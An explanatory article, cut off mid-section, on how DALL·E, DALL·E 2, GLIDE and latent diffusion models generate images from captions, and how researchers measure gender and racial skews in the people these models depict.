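# DALL·E, DALL·E 2 and latent diffusion: how they generate images of people, and the gender and racial skews found in them

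## How text-to-image models learn from captioned pictures

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. The best-known early examples are DALL·E and DALL·E 2, both from OpenAI, and Stable Diffusion, which grew out of university research in Munich and Heidelberg. The prompt "a photo of a doctor" doesn't specify gender or race, but viewers will take the person in the picture for a man or a woman, of some skin colour and age, so the model has to fill in these details. Researchers have found that, over thousands of pictures, the resulting mix of genders and racial groups is skewed. The explanation starts with how these models learn.

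### Three papers in fourteen months

In February 2021, *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021) described DALL·E, which builds a picture from coded patches, one after another, much as a language model builds a sentence from words. In December of that year, *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) presented latent diffusion, the design behind Stable Diffusion. Like other diffusion models, it starts from random numbers and removes noise from them step by step. In April 2022, *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) described DALL·E 2, for which OpenAI also switched to diffusion. Its design, unCLIP, turns a caption into a single vector and the vector into a picture.

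*Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) describes the field's later move to flow matching, which also turns random noise into a finished picture but needs fewer steps. The models still learn from captioned pictures.

### Pictures and their captions

For DALL·E, Ramesh and colleagues collected 250 million pairs of images and accompanying text from the internet. Stable Diffusion's developers used LAION, a public collection of web images and captions. Its English part holds 2.3 billion pairs, according to *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023).

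A text-to-image model is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. DALL·E has 12 billion of them. During training, a computer feeds the model a picture and its caption, measures how far the model's output is from the correct output for that pair, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with more pairs, millions of times. The model can learn what a doctor looks like only from the pictures whose captions contain the word "doctor", based on what those pictures have in common and the proportions in which they differ.

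Many captions leave out details that the picture shows. One that Seshadri and colleagues quote from LAION begins "Portrait of a salesperson standing in front of electrical wire spool". A reader cannot tell from those words whether the salesperson is a man or a woman, but can usually tell from the photograph. The model trains on both the caption and the photograph, so it can learn to associate a word with an appearance that no caption mentions.

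### Embeddings and CLIP

To compare a sentence with a picture, a computer first has to turn each into an embedding, a list of numbers (or vector) that represents it. Similar texts and images get similar embeddings. The usual measure of similarity, cosine similarity, treats each embedding as an arrow and depends only on the angle between two arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Each image embedding in DALL·E 2 contains 1,024 numbers.

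Those embeddings come from CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million image-text pairs (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They gathered the pairs by searching for texts containing any of 500,000 queries, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. This limit evens out the collection across search terms, but not necessarily across the kinds of people in the pictures.

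CLIP has two encoders, one that turns images into vectors and one that does the same for text. Radford and colleagues first tried to train a system to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly. They switched to the easier task of matching each image in a batch with its caption, which researchers call contrastive training. The entries below are invented cosine similarities for a toy batch of three images and three captions.

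| | "a doctor with a patient" | "a dog on a beach" | "a red bicycle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of the doctor | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Picture of the dog | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Picture of the bicycle | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

Of the nine pairings, the three on the diagonal are correct and the other six are wrong. The training program divides every similarity by a small number called the temperature, which starts at 0.07, and converts each row into probabilities that sum to one. For the picture of the doctor, the right caption then gets about 92 per cent. The penalty shrinks as that figure approaches 100. A second calculation does the same down the columns, matching each caption to a picture. The program adjusts both encoders to raise the similarities on the diagonal and lower the other six. In the real training, a batch held 32,768 pairs, which makes more than a billion possible pairings.

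The encoders learn to record whatever helps distinguish one image-caption pair from another. When captions mention women, men, beards or headscarves, an image embedding that records these features will match its caption better than one that omits them. So there is good reason to expect a CLIP embedding of a portrait to contain information about the sitter's apparent gender, although no one set that as a goal.

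The first DALL·E used CLIP, which does not generate images itself, to rank finished candidate images by how well they matched the caption. DALL·E 2's image generator works from CLIP embeddings.

### Diffusion

The drawing in DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion follows a recipe that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed could produce high-quality images. It begins by ruining pictures. Take a training image x₀ and mix it with random noise ε, a little at an early step and a great deal at a late one:

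x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here t is the step number, and ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 towards 0 as t grows. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. With their settings, the image has a weight of about 0.28 by step 500, and the noise has a weight of 0.96. By step 1,000 the image's weight is below 0.01 and nothing recognisable remains.

A neural network then learns to undo the damage. The training program picks an image, a step and a fresh draw of noise at random, mixes them by the formula above, and gives the network only the noisy result and the step number. The network, written ε_θ, outputs its estimate of the noise. The quantity that training drives down is the loss:

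E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

The expression between the double bars is the difference between the true noise and the estimate. Squaring that difference for each pixel value and adding the results gives the size of the error. E is the average over images, steps and draws of noise, and θ is the network's parameters.

To generate a picture, the program runs the process backwards. It starts from pure random numbers, has the network estimate the noise in them, subtracts a fraction of that estimate, adds back a small amount of fresh noise, and repeats until it reaches step zero. A different random start gives a different picture. A trained model can therefore produce a range of pictures, some more probable than others, and each run produces one of them.

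The 2020 model took no text. To make a diffusion model follow prompts, developers add a text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors the image network can use. They train on captioned pictures with the same loss, so the network estimates the noise from both the caption and the noisy image. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *GLIDE* (2021), with a model of 3.5 billion parameters and DALL·E's training data. In theory, a network that fitted its data perfectly would reproduce the data's proportions. If a quarter of the training pictures with a certain caption showed a woman, about a quarter of the pictures it generated from that caption would too. Real systems depart from this, partly because hardly anyone runs them without guidance.

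### Guidance

Guidance is a setting, applied while the model generates, that pushes the image harder towards the prompt. An early version steered the process with a separate image classifier. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, got rid of the classifier with a small change to training: for a random portion of the examples they blanked out the label that told the network what the picture showed. Nichol and colleagues did the same with captions, replacing 20 per cent of them with an empty text in a last round of training. The same network can then estimate the noise with the prompt or without it, and the program exaggerates the difference between the two estimates:

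ε̂ = ε(no prompt) + s[ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)]

When the guidance scale s is 1, the two "no prompt" terms cancel and only ε(prompt) remains, so s = 1 means no guidance. Suppose that for one pixel value the estimate is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. At s = 3 the program uses 0.2 + 3 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 1.1, which is well above both estimates. The convention varies between papers. Ho and Salimans write the scale as w, with s = 1 + w, so w = 0 means no guidance.

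With guidance, GLIDE produced samples that human judges preferred to DALL·E's 87 per cent of the time for realism and 69 per cent of the time for fit to the caption. But guidance also reduces variety, as Ho and Salimans found on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted by what they show. One of their measures was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues defined in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) as the distance between generated and real images in the mean and covariance of the features that an image-recognition network extracts from them. A lower FID is better. On small images, the best FID was 1.55, with slight guidance (s = 1.1), and it worsened to 26.2 by s = 5. The Inception score, which is higher when a classifier can label the pictures with confidence, rose from 54 without guidance to 260 at s = 5. Strong guidance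 therefore made the pictures clearer examples of their category but more alike.

FID is a rough measure for images of people. It relies on a network trained on ImageNet, and *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) collects evidence that FID can mislead on images unlike ImageNet's, including human faces. A low FID also doesn't show that a model's images are balanced between groups, because the real images used as the reference may be unbalanced themselves.

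*Generative Models* (2026), a recent overview, still describes guidance as trading diversity for a closer match. Ho and Salimans noted that this loss of variety could do harm in released systems when some parts of the data are already underrepresented. Their experiments did not count people, so separate evidence is needed to tell whether guidance changes the shares of men and women or only makes the pictures of each more uniform.

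### Two meanings of "latent"

Both diffusion papers have "latent" in their titles, but the word has a different meaning in each. In the paper by Rombach and colleagues, a latent is an image compressed by an autoencoder, which has one network to compress images and another, the decoder, to rebuild them. This latent is a small grid of numbers that keeps the layout of the picture, and the decoder can restore the pixels from it almost exactly. The "CLIP latent" in the DALL·E 2 paper is a CLIP embedding, a single vector for the whole image. It holds the subject and style but drops much of the detail, so many different pictures can come from the same vector. A finding about what a CLIP embedding records about a person therefore does not carry over to an autoencoder latent.

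### How researchers describe a lopsided result

Studies of who appears in generated pictures mostly use neutral prompts, which ask for a person without naming gender, race or ethnicity. Seshadri and colleagues used prompts such as "A portrait photo of a/an [OCCUPATION]" and left out gender words to measure what the model generates without them.

The figure in a generated picture has no identity, so its perceived gender and race are the labels that a viewer or a classifier program gives it. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, treat their software's labels as a proxy for how a figure presents, and warn that the labels' accuracy varies with skin tone and image style. The software also sorts every figure into "man" or "woman". Seshadri and colleagues use the same two categories. They accept that this leaves out non-binary people, but argue that guessing at non-binary gender from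 looks would risk misrepresenting them.

A skew is a difference between the groups' shares in the generated pictures and a stated yardstick, so its size and direction depend on the yardstick. In an invented example, viewers perceive 40 of 100 generated pharmacists as women. That is 10 percentage points below an equal share. If women make up 55 per cent of working pharmacists, it is 15 points below their share of the profession. If they appear in 35 per cent of the training pictures of pharmacists, it is 5 points above their share of those pictures.

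Bias amplification is a skew in the output larger than the one in the training data. Seshadri and colleagues compute it, for one occupation, as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women among the generated pictures and T the percentage among the training pictures. The invented pharmacists give 10 − 15 = −5, a reduction. Had only 25 of the 100 been women, the result would be 25 − 15 = 10, an amplification. The formula is blind to reversals, since a change from 35 per cent women to 65 gives zero, and the researchers leave out occupations where the majority flips. The value also depends on the wording of the prompt and on which training pictures one counts as showing the occupation.

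Other researchers use "amplification" for a comparison with the labour market. Gupta and Brown define an "amplification gap" as the percentage of women in the pictures minus their percentage in the US workforce, so a negative number means too few women. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) subtracts in the opposite order, so a positive number means too few. The pharmacists would score −15 points on the first measure and +0.15 on the second. A model that matched the gender balance of its training data exactly could still show such a gap if women's share of the pictures on the web differed from their share of the workforce.

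## DALL·E and DALL·E 2: from image tokens to CLIP embeddings

DALL·E and DALL·E 2 share a training dataset and several developers, but they generate images differently. DALL·E generates an image one token at a time, whereas DALL·E 2 first generates a CLIP embedding and then an image to match it. The two systems therefore fill in details that the prompt leaves open, such as a doctor's gender, at different stages.

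### Turning a picture into codes

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, works on a sequence of tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. Text fits that format easily, but a colour picture of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers, three for each pixel, and a sequence that long would need far too much memory. In the DALL·E paper, Ramesh and colleagues also argue that a model that predicts pixels uses much of its capacity on fine texture and too little on the larger shapes by which people recognise objects.

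OpenAI first trained a compressor, a discrete variational autoencoder. Its encoder divides the picture into a 32 × 32 grid, in which each cell corresponds to 8 × 8 pixels, and gives every cell one of 8,192 codes. Its decoder turns the 1,024 codes back into a picture. The sequence of codes is 192 times shorter than the list of pixel values. The autoencoder learns during training which code to use for which sort of patch. The rebuilt pictures lose some detail, such as the texture of a cat's fur or the writing on a shopfront, but the main features usually remain recognisable.

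Such an encoder is difficult to train because it has to pick a single code. Training improves a network through tiny changes to its parameters that reduce the error, but a tiny change here either leaves the code as it was or switches it to another, so there is no gradual change in the error to follow. Ramesh and colleagues got round this with the Gumbel-softmax relaxation. During training, the encoder passes on a weighted blend of codes, with some randomness added, and the program gradually sharpens the blend until a single code carries nearly all the weight.

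The mathematics behind the system is a lower bound on the probability of a picture x together with its caption y, where z stands for the grid of codes:

ln p(x, y) ≥ E[ln p(x | y, z)] − β · KL[q(y, z | x), p(y, z)]

E is an average over the codes that the encoder might assign to the picture. The term inside it is high when the decoder rebuilds the picture well from those codes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution over codes, q, is from the model's prior distribution, p(y, z). In the first stage of training, the prior gives all 8,192 codes equal probability, and only the encoder and decoder change. In the second stage, the developers freeze both and train a transformer to supply a much better p(y, z). The inequality strictly holds only when β is 1. Ramesh and colleagues raised it to 6.6 because the encoder then used more of the codes and the rebuilt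 pictures were closer to the originals.

### Predicting the codes one at a time

For each training pair, the program writes the caption as up to 256 text tokens, from a vocabulary of 16,384, and appends the picture's 1,024 image tokens. The transformer learns to predict every token from those before it:

p(y, z) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × … × p(token 1,280 | all earlier tokens)

Models that work this way are autoregressive. At each position, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the transformer gave to the correct token. If it spreads its probability evenly over the 8,192 image codes, the penalty is 9.01. The penalty falls to 2.30 if it gives the correct code a probability of 10 per cent, and to 1.61 at 20 per cent. Because the aim was to produce pictures, Ramesh and colleagues gave the image tokens seven-eighths of the weight in the total penalty and the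 text tokens one-eighth.

The transformer has 64 layers. In every layer, an image token can draw on the whole caption but only on some earlier image tokens, such as those in the same column. Training ran for 430,000 updates of 1,024 pairs each, about 440 million pairs in total, so the model went through the 250 million pairs in its training set less than twice. The developers held back about 606,000 images to check whether the model was merely memorising the rest, and found no sign that it was.

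To generate a picture, the program feeds the user's prompt to the transformer, which gives a probability to each of the 8,192 codes for the top left cell. The program draws one code at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and moves on to the next cell, row by row, until it has all 1,024. The decoder then turns the codes into pixels. Each draw affects the ones after it, so in a portrait, where the hair usually comes before the chin, a code near the top of the grid can change which faces are likely.

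### Choosing the best of 512

DALL·E's raw output was uneven, and the developers showed only selected images. For each caption, the transformer generated 512 images, CLIP scored how well each one matched the caption, and the program kept the best. On MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with written captions, both FID and the Inception score improved clearly as the number of candidate images per caption rose to 32, with diminishing returns beyond that.

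If CLIP scores some depictions of a doctor higher than others, this selection will affect both image quality and the mix of people shown. Ramesh and colleagues did not compare the mix in the selected images with the mix in the 512 that the transformer produced.

In the main test of DALL·E, five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared its pictures with those of DF-GAN for 1,000 captions from MS-COCO. DF-GAN, then among the best systems on that collection, is a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. DALL·E won the majority vote for realism in 90.0 per cent of cases and for matching the caption in 93.3 per cent. The result is more impressive because DF-GAN had trained on MS-COCO, whereas DALL·E had not trained on its captions. However, unless the paper states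 otherwise, its DALL·E pictures are the best of 512 as ranked by CLIP, so the vote probably measures the transformer and CLIP's selection together.

The automatic scores were less one-sided. DALL·E's FID on MS-COCO was within two points of the best earlier system's. When the researchers slightly blurred both the real and the generated pictures, DALL·E led by about six points, as expected, since its codes discard fine detail. On a specialised set of bird photographs, it trailed the leading system by nearly 40 points.

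None of these tests concerned the people in the pictures, and Ramesh and colleagues do not discuss bias or how DALL·E depicts people. They describe filtering the training data by caption length and language, stock phrases and image shape. The instructions to the voters included the caption "a man walks across a street with a stop sign in the foreground", which a picture could match equally well whatever the man's skin colour or age. DALL·E could therefore have reached 93.3 per cent with any mix of people, as long as the pictures matched what the captions mentioned.

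### Splitting the task in two

DALL·E 2 has two main parts, a prior that produces a CLIP image embedding from the caption and a decoder that uses diffusion to turn the embedding into a picture. The name unCLIP refers to the decoder, which inverts CLIP's image encoder.

The justification is a short derivation. Let x be a picture, y a caption and z_i the CLIP embedding of the picture. What the system needs is P(x | y), the probability of each picture given the caption. CLIP's image encoder always gives the same picture the same embedding, so once x is known, z_i adds no information:

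P(x | y) = P(x, z_i | y)

The chain rule of probability splits the right-hand side into two factors:

P(x, z_i | y) = P(z_i | y) · P(x | z_i, y)

The prior models P(z_i | y), and the decoder models P(x | z_i, y). In a simplified example, a caption leads to only two embeddings, one for indoor scenes and one for outdoor scenes. If the prior produces the outdoor embedding 30 per cent of the time, and the decoder turns that embedding into a certain picture 10 per cent of the time, the picture has a probability of 0.3 × 0.1 = 3 per cent. Splitting generation into these two steps does not in itself introduce skew, because if both parts matched the training data perfectly, every picture would have the same probability as it does in the data.

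### The prior

In the DALL·E 2 paper, Ramesh and colleagues built two versions of the prior, each with a billion parameters. One is autoregressive and predicts the embedding as a sequence of discrete values, one at a time, much as DALL·E predicts a picture. It uses principal component analysis to re-express the embeddings along new axes, ordered by how much the embeddings vary along each. The first 319 axes preserved nearly all the information in the 1,024 numbers of a CLIP embedding, with an average error below 1 per cent. The program rounds the value on each axis to one of 1,024 levels, and a transformer predicts the 319 levels in order, starting with the axis that varies most.

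The transformer also receives a number indicating how well the image embedding should match the caption. This number is the dot product of the image embedding and the caption's text embedding, z_t, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. During training, it is the true value for the pair. During generation, the program picks a value from the top half of the range to steer the transformer toward a better than average match.

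The other version is a diffusion model. It applies the recipe for pictures to a vector: the training program mixes the embedding with random noise, and a transformer learns to recover it. The transformer's input is a sequence that holds the encoded caption, the text embedding z_t, the step number and the noisy embedding, and at the end comes a slot where it writes its answer. The loss is

L = E‖f_θ(z_i^(t), t, y) − z_i‖²

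Here z_i^(t) is the embedding with the noise of step t mixed in, and f_θ is the transformer's estimate of the clean embedding. Ho and colleagues' image model estimated the noise instead. Either estimate determines the other, because the noisy vector is a known mixture of the clean embedding and the noise, but Ramesh and colleagues got better results by predicting the embedding directly.

During generation, the diffusion prior produces two embeddings from different random starts, and the program keeps the one with the higher dot product with z_t. DALL·E makes a similar selection from 512 finished images, whereas DALL·E 2 makes this one before any image is generated. Choosing between two embeddings favors those close to the caption's, so the finished system no longer samples exactly from P(z_i | y), the distribution used in the derivation.

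The diffusion prior matched or beat the autoregressive one in all the main comparisons and took less computing power to train.

### The decoder and the upsamplers

The decoder is a modified version of GLIDE, OpenAI's earlier diffusion model, and is the same size. It adds one version of the CLIP embedding to the signal that carries the step number, and turns another into four extra tokens, which it appends to the encoded caption. The developers kept the caption as an input, hoping it would supply aspects of language that CLIP misses.

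To make guidance possible, the training program blanked out the caption half of the time and the embedding either 5 or 10 per cent of the time. Ramesh and colleagues give both figures, in different passages.

The decoder produces images of only 64 × 64 pixels. Two more diffusion models, called upsamplers, enlarge them to 256 × 256 and then to 1,024 × 1,024. During training, the developers slightly blurred or otherwise damaged the small images to make the upsamplers less sensitive to flaws in the decoder's output. Neither upsampler receives the caption as input, because adding it brought no benefit, and neither uses guidance.

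The prompt "a photo of a doctor" would pass through the system with the diffusion prior as follows.

1. CLIP's text encoder turns the prompt into the text embedding z_t.
2. The program draws 1,024 random numbers, and the prior removes noise from them in 64 steps, which yields an image embedding. The program repeats this with fresh random numbers and keeps whichever embedding has the higher dot product with z_t.
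3. The decoder starts from a 64 × 64 field of random noise and, in 250 steps, turns it into a small picture that fits the embedding and the prompt.
4. The first upsampler enlarges the picture to 256 × 256 in 27 steps.
5. The second upsampler enlarges it to 1,024 × 1,024 in 15 steps.

Suppose the embedding kept in step 2 is close to those of photographs of a grey-haired man in a white coat. The decoder will then probably draw such a man, whatever random noise it starts from, though his pose and the room behind him may vary. If the user runs the prompt again, the prior starts from different random numbers and may produce an embedding close to those of photographs of a young woman in scrubs. The upsamplers also affect how the person looks. In a full-length view on a 64-pixel picture, a head may be only eight pixels high, so they have to generate most of the detail in the face.

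### What the embedding keeps

How much the prior decides depends on what information a CLIP embedding contains. To examine this, Ramesh and colleagues encoded a surrealist painting with CLIP and decoded the embedding several times with different random noise. Features that stay the same across the decoded images must be in the embedding, while those that change are probably missing from it. The painting's clock and style stayed the same, and less essential details varied.

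They also rebuilt pictures from only part of the embedding, using between 20 and 320 principal components. The early components captured the general content of a scene, such as food and perhaps a container. Later ones added that the food was tomatoes and the container was a bottle.

A stranger case involved an apple with a paper label that read "iPod". Used as a classifier, CLIP assigned a probability of 99.98 per cent to "iPod" and 0.02 per cent to "Granny Smith", the variety of apple. Yet from the same embedding, the decoder produced images of apples and never an iPod. The embedding still contained the apple, so a classification by CLIP can be a poor guide to what an embedding contains.

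Researchers can also edit the embedding. They computed the difference between the text embeddings of "a photo of an adult lion" and "a photo of lion cub", then rotated a lion picture's embedding in that direction. The decoded lion looked younger, so age corresponds to a direction in the space of CLIP embeddings, at least for lions. The paper includes no such experiment on people's apparent gender or skin colour. Decoding each portrait's embedding repeatedly would directly test whether the embedding determines these traits.

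### Whether the prior is needed

Since CLIP places texts and images in the same space, the decoder could use the caption's text embedding directly, without the prior. Ramesh and colleagues tested this with small models and compared the best FID each approach reached across a range of guidance settings.

| Input to the decoder | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Image embedding from the prior | 7.99 |
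| Text embedding, with a decoder trained on text embeddings | 9.16 |
| Text embedding, with a decoder trained on image embeddings | 16.55 |

The poor result in the last row shows that a caption's embedding works badly in place of an image's, even though CLIP is trained to place matching captions and images close together. A decoder trained on text embeddings closes most of the gap. Human judges preferred the version with the prior over that decoder 57.0 per cent of the time for photorealism and 53.1 per cent for matching the caption, each with a margin of error of 3.1 points. The preference is clear for photorealism but barely distinguishable from an even split for caption match.

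The prior is also a source of variety, because it gives each picture its own embedding. Without it, every picture generated from a given caption would start from the same text embedding, and only the decoder's random noise could make them differ.

### The comparison with GLIDE

GLIDE is a good benchmark for the new design because it has the same decoder network but no CLIP embedding. Judges compared single pictures from the two systems for photorealism and caption match. For diversity, they chose the more diverse of two grids of 16 pictures, both made from the same caption. The captions came from MS-COCO. The figures below are the percentages of comparisons that unCLIP won, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

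| Version of unCLIP | Photorealism | Caption match | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive prior | 47.1 ± 3.1 | 41.1 ± 3.0 | 62.6 ± 3.0 |
| Diffusion prior | 48.9 ± 3.1 | 45.3 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.8 |

With the diffusion prior, unCLIP roughly tied with GLIDE on photorealism, lost by a modest margin on caption match and won easily on diversity.

Ramesh and colleagues ran GLIDE at several guidance scales to test whether weaker guidance would make its pictures as diverse as unCLIP's. At a scale of 2.0, GLIDE came very close to unCLIP in photorealism and caption match, but its pictures were still less diverse. unCLIP also had a better (lower) FID on MS-COCO. With the diffusion prior it scored 10.39, against 12.24 for GLIDE and about 28 for the first DALL·E, and its FID worsened much less than GLIDE's as guidance increased.

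This is because guidance exaggerates the effect of whatever description the network receives. GLIDE receives only the caption, which is the same for every picture in the grid, so strong guidance pushes all 16 pictures towards the same typical features. In unCLIP, each picture has its own embedding, and guidance pushes the picture towards that embedding. With the prompt "A green vase filled with red roses sitting on top of table", GLIDE's vases converged in camera angle, colour and size as the guidance scale increased. For unCLIP, the researchers held the embeddings fixed and guided only the decoder. Lighting and shadows became more realistic, while the content of each scene stayed the same.

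DALL·E 2's prior ran without guidance because guiding it made the results worse. If the embedding encodes a figure's apparent gender, stronger guidance in the decoder should keep the shares of men and women roughly the same as those the prior produced.

### "Diversity" without a count of people

In these experiments, diversity means that the pictures made from one caption differ from each other. The judges chose the grid that looked more diverse, and nobody recorded their reasons. Sixteen pictures of white male doctors in varied rooms, poses and camera angles could beat sixteen near-identical studio portraits, even if half of the portraits showed women. The 70.5 per cent is evidence of variety between pictures, but it does not measure demographic variety.

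A prior that followed its training data faithfully would produce more varied pictures than GLIDE under strong guidance, but it would still reproduce any imbalance in the data. Ramesh and colleagues wrote that more research was needed on how the new architecture changes the way the model learns biases from its training data.

The published measurements also come from a different model than the one the public used. For the product, OpenAI trained similar networks for longer, on a larger dataset filtered for aesthetic quality and safety. Filtering can change who appears in the data, so the paper's models and the product may depict people differently.

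### Colours on the wrong cube

Both systems had trouble matching properties to the right objects, a problem researchers call binding. Given "an illustration of a baby hedgehog in a christmas sweater walking a dog", the first DALL·E sometimes put sweaters on both animals, or drew a hedgehog walking a smaller hedgehog.

DALL·E 2 mixed up the colours more often than GLIDE when given the prompt "a red cube on top of a blue cube". Ramesh and colleagues suspected that the CLIP embedding was the cause. When they encoded real pictures and decoded the embeddings without a prompt, objects still swapped colours, and in one case the relative sizes of two objects came out wrong. The information must therefore be lost in the embedding or when the decoder turns it into an image.

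CLIP's training makes this plausible, because the encoders only have to tell the right caption from the others in the batch. A batch will seldom contain both "a red cube on top of a blue cube" and "a blue cube on top of a red cube", so a vector that records red, blue and two cubes is nearly always enough. The decoder also receives the caption, which specifies the arrangement, but Ramesh and colleagues found that this helped little. They suggested that DALL·E 2 garbles lettering for a similar reason, since the embedding may not record how words are spelled.

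This weakness limits what a careful prompt can achieve. When a user describes two people of different genders, ages or skin colours, the system may include all the requested features but attach some to the wrong person.

### What OpenAI built next

DALL·E 3, released in 2023, dropped the CLIP embedding as the link between prompt and image. Betker, Goh and colleagues state in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* that they do not cover the model's implementation, but their appendices name its main components. T5-XXL, a text encoder taken from a language model, turns the prompt into vectors. A latent diffusion model then generates a compressed image in the format of Rombach and colleagues' autoencoder, and a small diffusion model trained by OpenAI converts that image to pixels in two steps. DALL·E 3 is therefore closer in basic structure to Stable Diffusion than to DALL·E 2.

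The paper focuses on training captions. Betker and colleagues attributed much of the trouble models have following prompts to captions from the web, which often leave out what a picture shows or describe something else. One photograph of a bathtub, for example, was captioned with an advertisement for a plumbing shop. They trained a captioning model to write new descriptions, and trained DALL·E 3 on a mixture of 95 per cent synthetic captions and 5 per cent original ones. In a test of whether objects had the colours given in the prompt, DALL·E 3 scored 81.1 per cent, against 59.2 for DALL·E 2. The researchers caution that DALL·E 3 differs from its predecessor in many ways, so the captions alone don't explain the improvement.

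Synthetic captions can also introduce bias in a new way. Betker and colleagues warn that a captioning model may produce patterns that are hard to detect and that the image model will learn. Their examples, such as letter case and caption length, are harmless. But the captioning model also determines when a caption describes someone as a woman or an old man and when it says only "a person", and Betker and colleagues did not test the effect of this. They refer readers to a separate document for OpenAI's evaluation of bias.

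In March 2025 OpenAI moved image generation into GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. In an addendum to the model's system card (the safety document published with a release), OpenAI (2025) describes the new generator as autoregressive and contrasts it with DALL·E, "which operates as a diffusion model". That is true of DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, but the original DALL·E was also autoregressive, so OpenAI had returned to the autoregressive approach it used in 2021.

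The Verge reported that the new system builds images left to right and top to bottom. Gabriel Goh, who worked on the first DALL·E and led the work on image generation for GPT-4o, speculated to The Verge that this order might explain why the system is better at lettering and binding. OpenAI said in *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) that the model could handle 10 to 20 objects in one prompt, compared with five to eight for other systems.

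The same announcement contains a hint about the rest of the design. One sample prompt is for a photograph of a whiteboard showing a diagram that leads from tokens through a transformer and a diffusion stage to pixels. Another line on the board is a proposal for an autoregressive prior with "a powerful decoder", wording similar to that of the DALL·E 2 paper. This design would combine a transformer, as in DALL·E, with a diffusion decoder, as in DALL·E 2. But the text is part of a demonstration, and OpenAI did not present it as a description of GPT-4o.

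OpenAI has since disclosed less about its image models. ChatGPT Images 2.0 came out in April 2026 with a "thinking" mode that can reason about a prompt and search the web before generating an image, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reports that the company called the system a "generalist model" and declined to say whether it uses diffusion, autoregression or a mixture. OpenAI scheduled DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 for retirement on 12 May 2026.

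Images 2.5 followed in September and Images 2.6 in November. By then people were making 4 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's tools, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* names the broad sources of the training data and describes the safety filters, but gives neither the architecture nor any count of who appears in the pictures. Outside researchers can at least try to trace a skew in DALL·E 2 to its prior, but they can't trace one in these newer models to a particular component, so they have to prompt the product and count the results.

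## Latent diffusion and Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion is much easier to examine than OpenAI's image models because anyone can download it and run it on their own computer. Latent diffusion makes it small enough to run there. An autoencoder learns to compress pictures into small grids of numbers, a diffusion model generates a new grid, and the autoencoder's decoder turns the grid into pixels.

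Rombach and colleagues developed latent diffusion to reduce the computation that diffusion models need. They reported that training one of the best pixel-based diffusion models took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100 graphics processor, and that generating 50,000 pictures took about five days on the newer A100.

### Dividing the work

Much of the data in a digital photograph is detail that viewers don't notice, such as the exact grain of a painted wall, but a diffusion model that works on pixels has to process all of it at every step. Rombach and colleagues divide what such a model learns into perceptual compression, which discards this detail, and semantic compression, which captures what the pictures show and how the parts of a scene fit together. They used an autoencoder for the perceptual part and a diffusion model for the semantic part.

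The encoder E turns a picture x, with height H, width W and three colour values per pixel, into a latent:

z = E(x)

The latent z is a grid of height h and width w, with c numbers (channels) in each cell. For an image H pixels high and W pixels wide, the downsampling factor is f = H/h = W/w, so each cell covers a patch f pixels wide. The decoder D rebuilds the image as D(z).

If training penalised only the squared differences between pixels, the rebuilt pictures would be blurry. Where the latent doesn't specify which way each hair runs, the output with the lowest expected error is an average of all the possibilities, a problem Shirvani describes for autoencoders in general. Rombach and colleagues therefore added two other penalties. A perceptual loss compares the features that an image-recognition network extracts from the original and rebuilt pictures. An adversarial loss comes from another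 network, which learns to tell rebuilt patches from real ones, and it trains the decoder to produce patches that this network classifies as real. *The unification of representation learning and generative modelling* (2025) points out that the decoder thus fills in plausible fine detail that the latent leaves out.

A further term keeps the latent numbers within a modest range, which makes diffusion on them easier. In one version, the encoder gives a mean μ and a variance σ² for each number, and the training program adds the penalty

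½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a standard normal distribution. It is zero when μ = 0 and σ² = 1, and rises to 2 when μ = 2 and σ² stays at 1. Rombach and colleagues gave it only a small weight. Their other version rounds each cell to the nearest entry in a learned list, much as DALL·E's autoencoder picks codes.

DALL·E's autoencoder also has a downsampling factor of 8, but it loses more of the image. On ImageNet photographs, Rombach and colleagues measured an FID of 32.01 between the originals and DALL·E's reconstructions, against 0.90 for their own autoencoder with the same factor and four channels.

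The autoencoders were trained on OpenImages, a public collection of photographs, without captions, so they have no way to associate the word "nurse" with any kind of person. Once trained, an autoencoder stays fixed and can be reused for many diffusion models.

### What the compression saves

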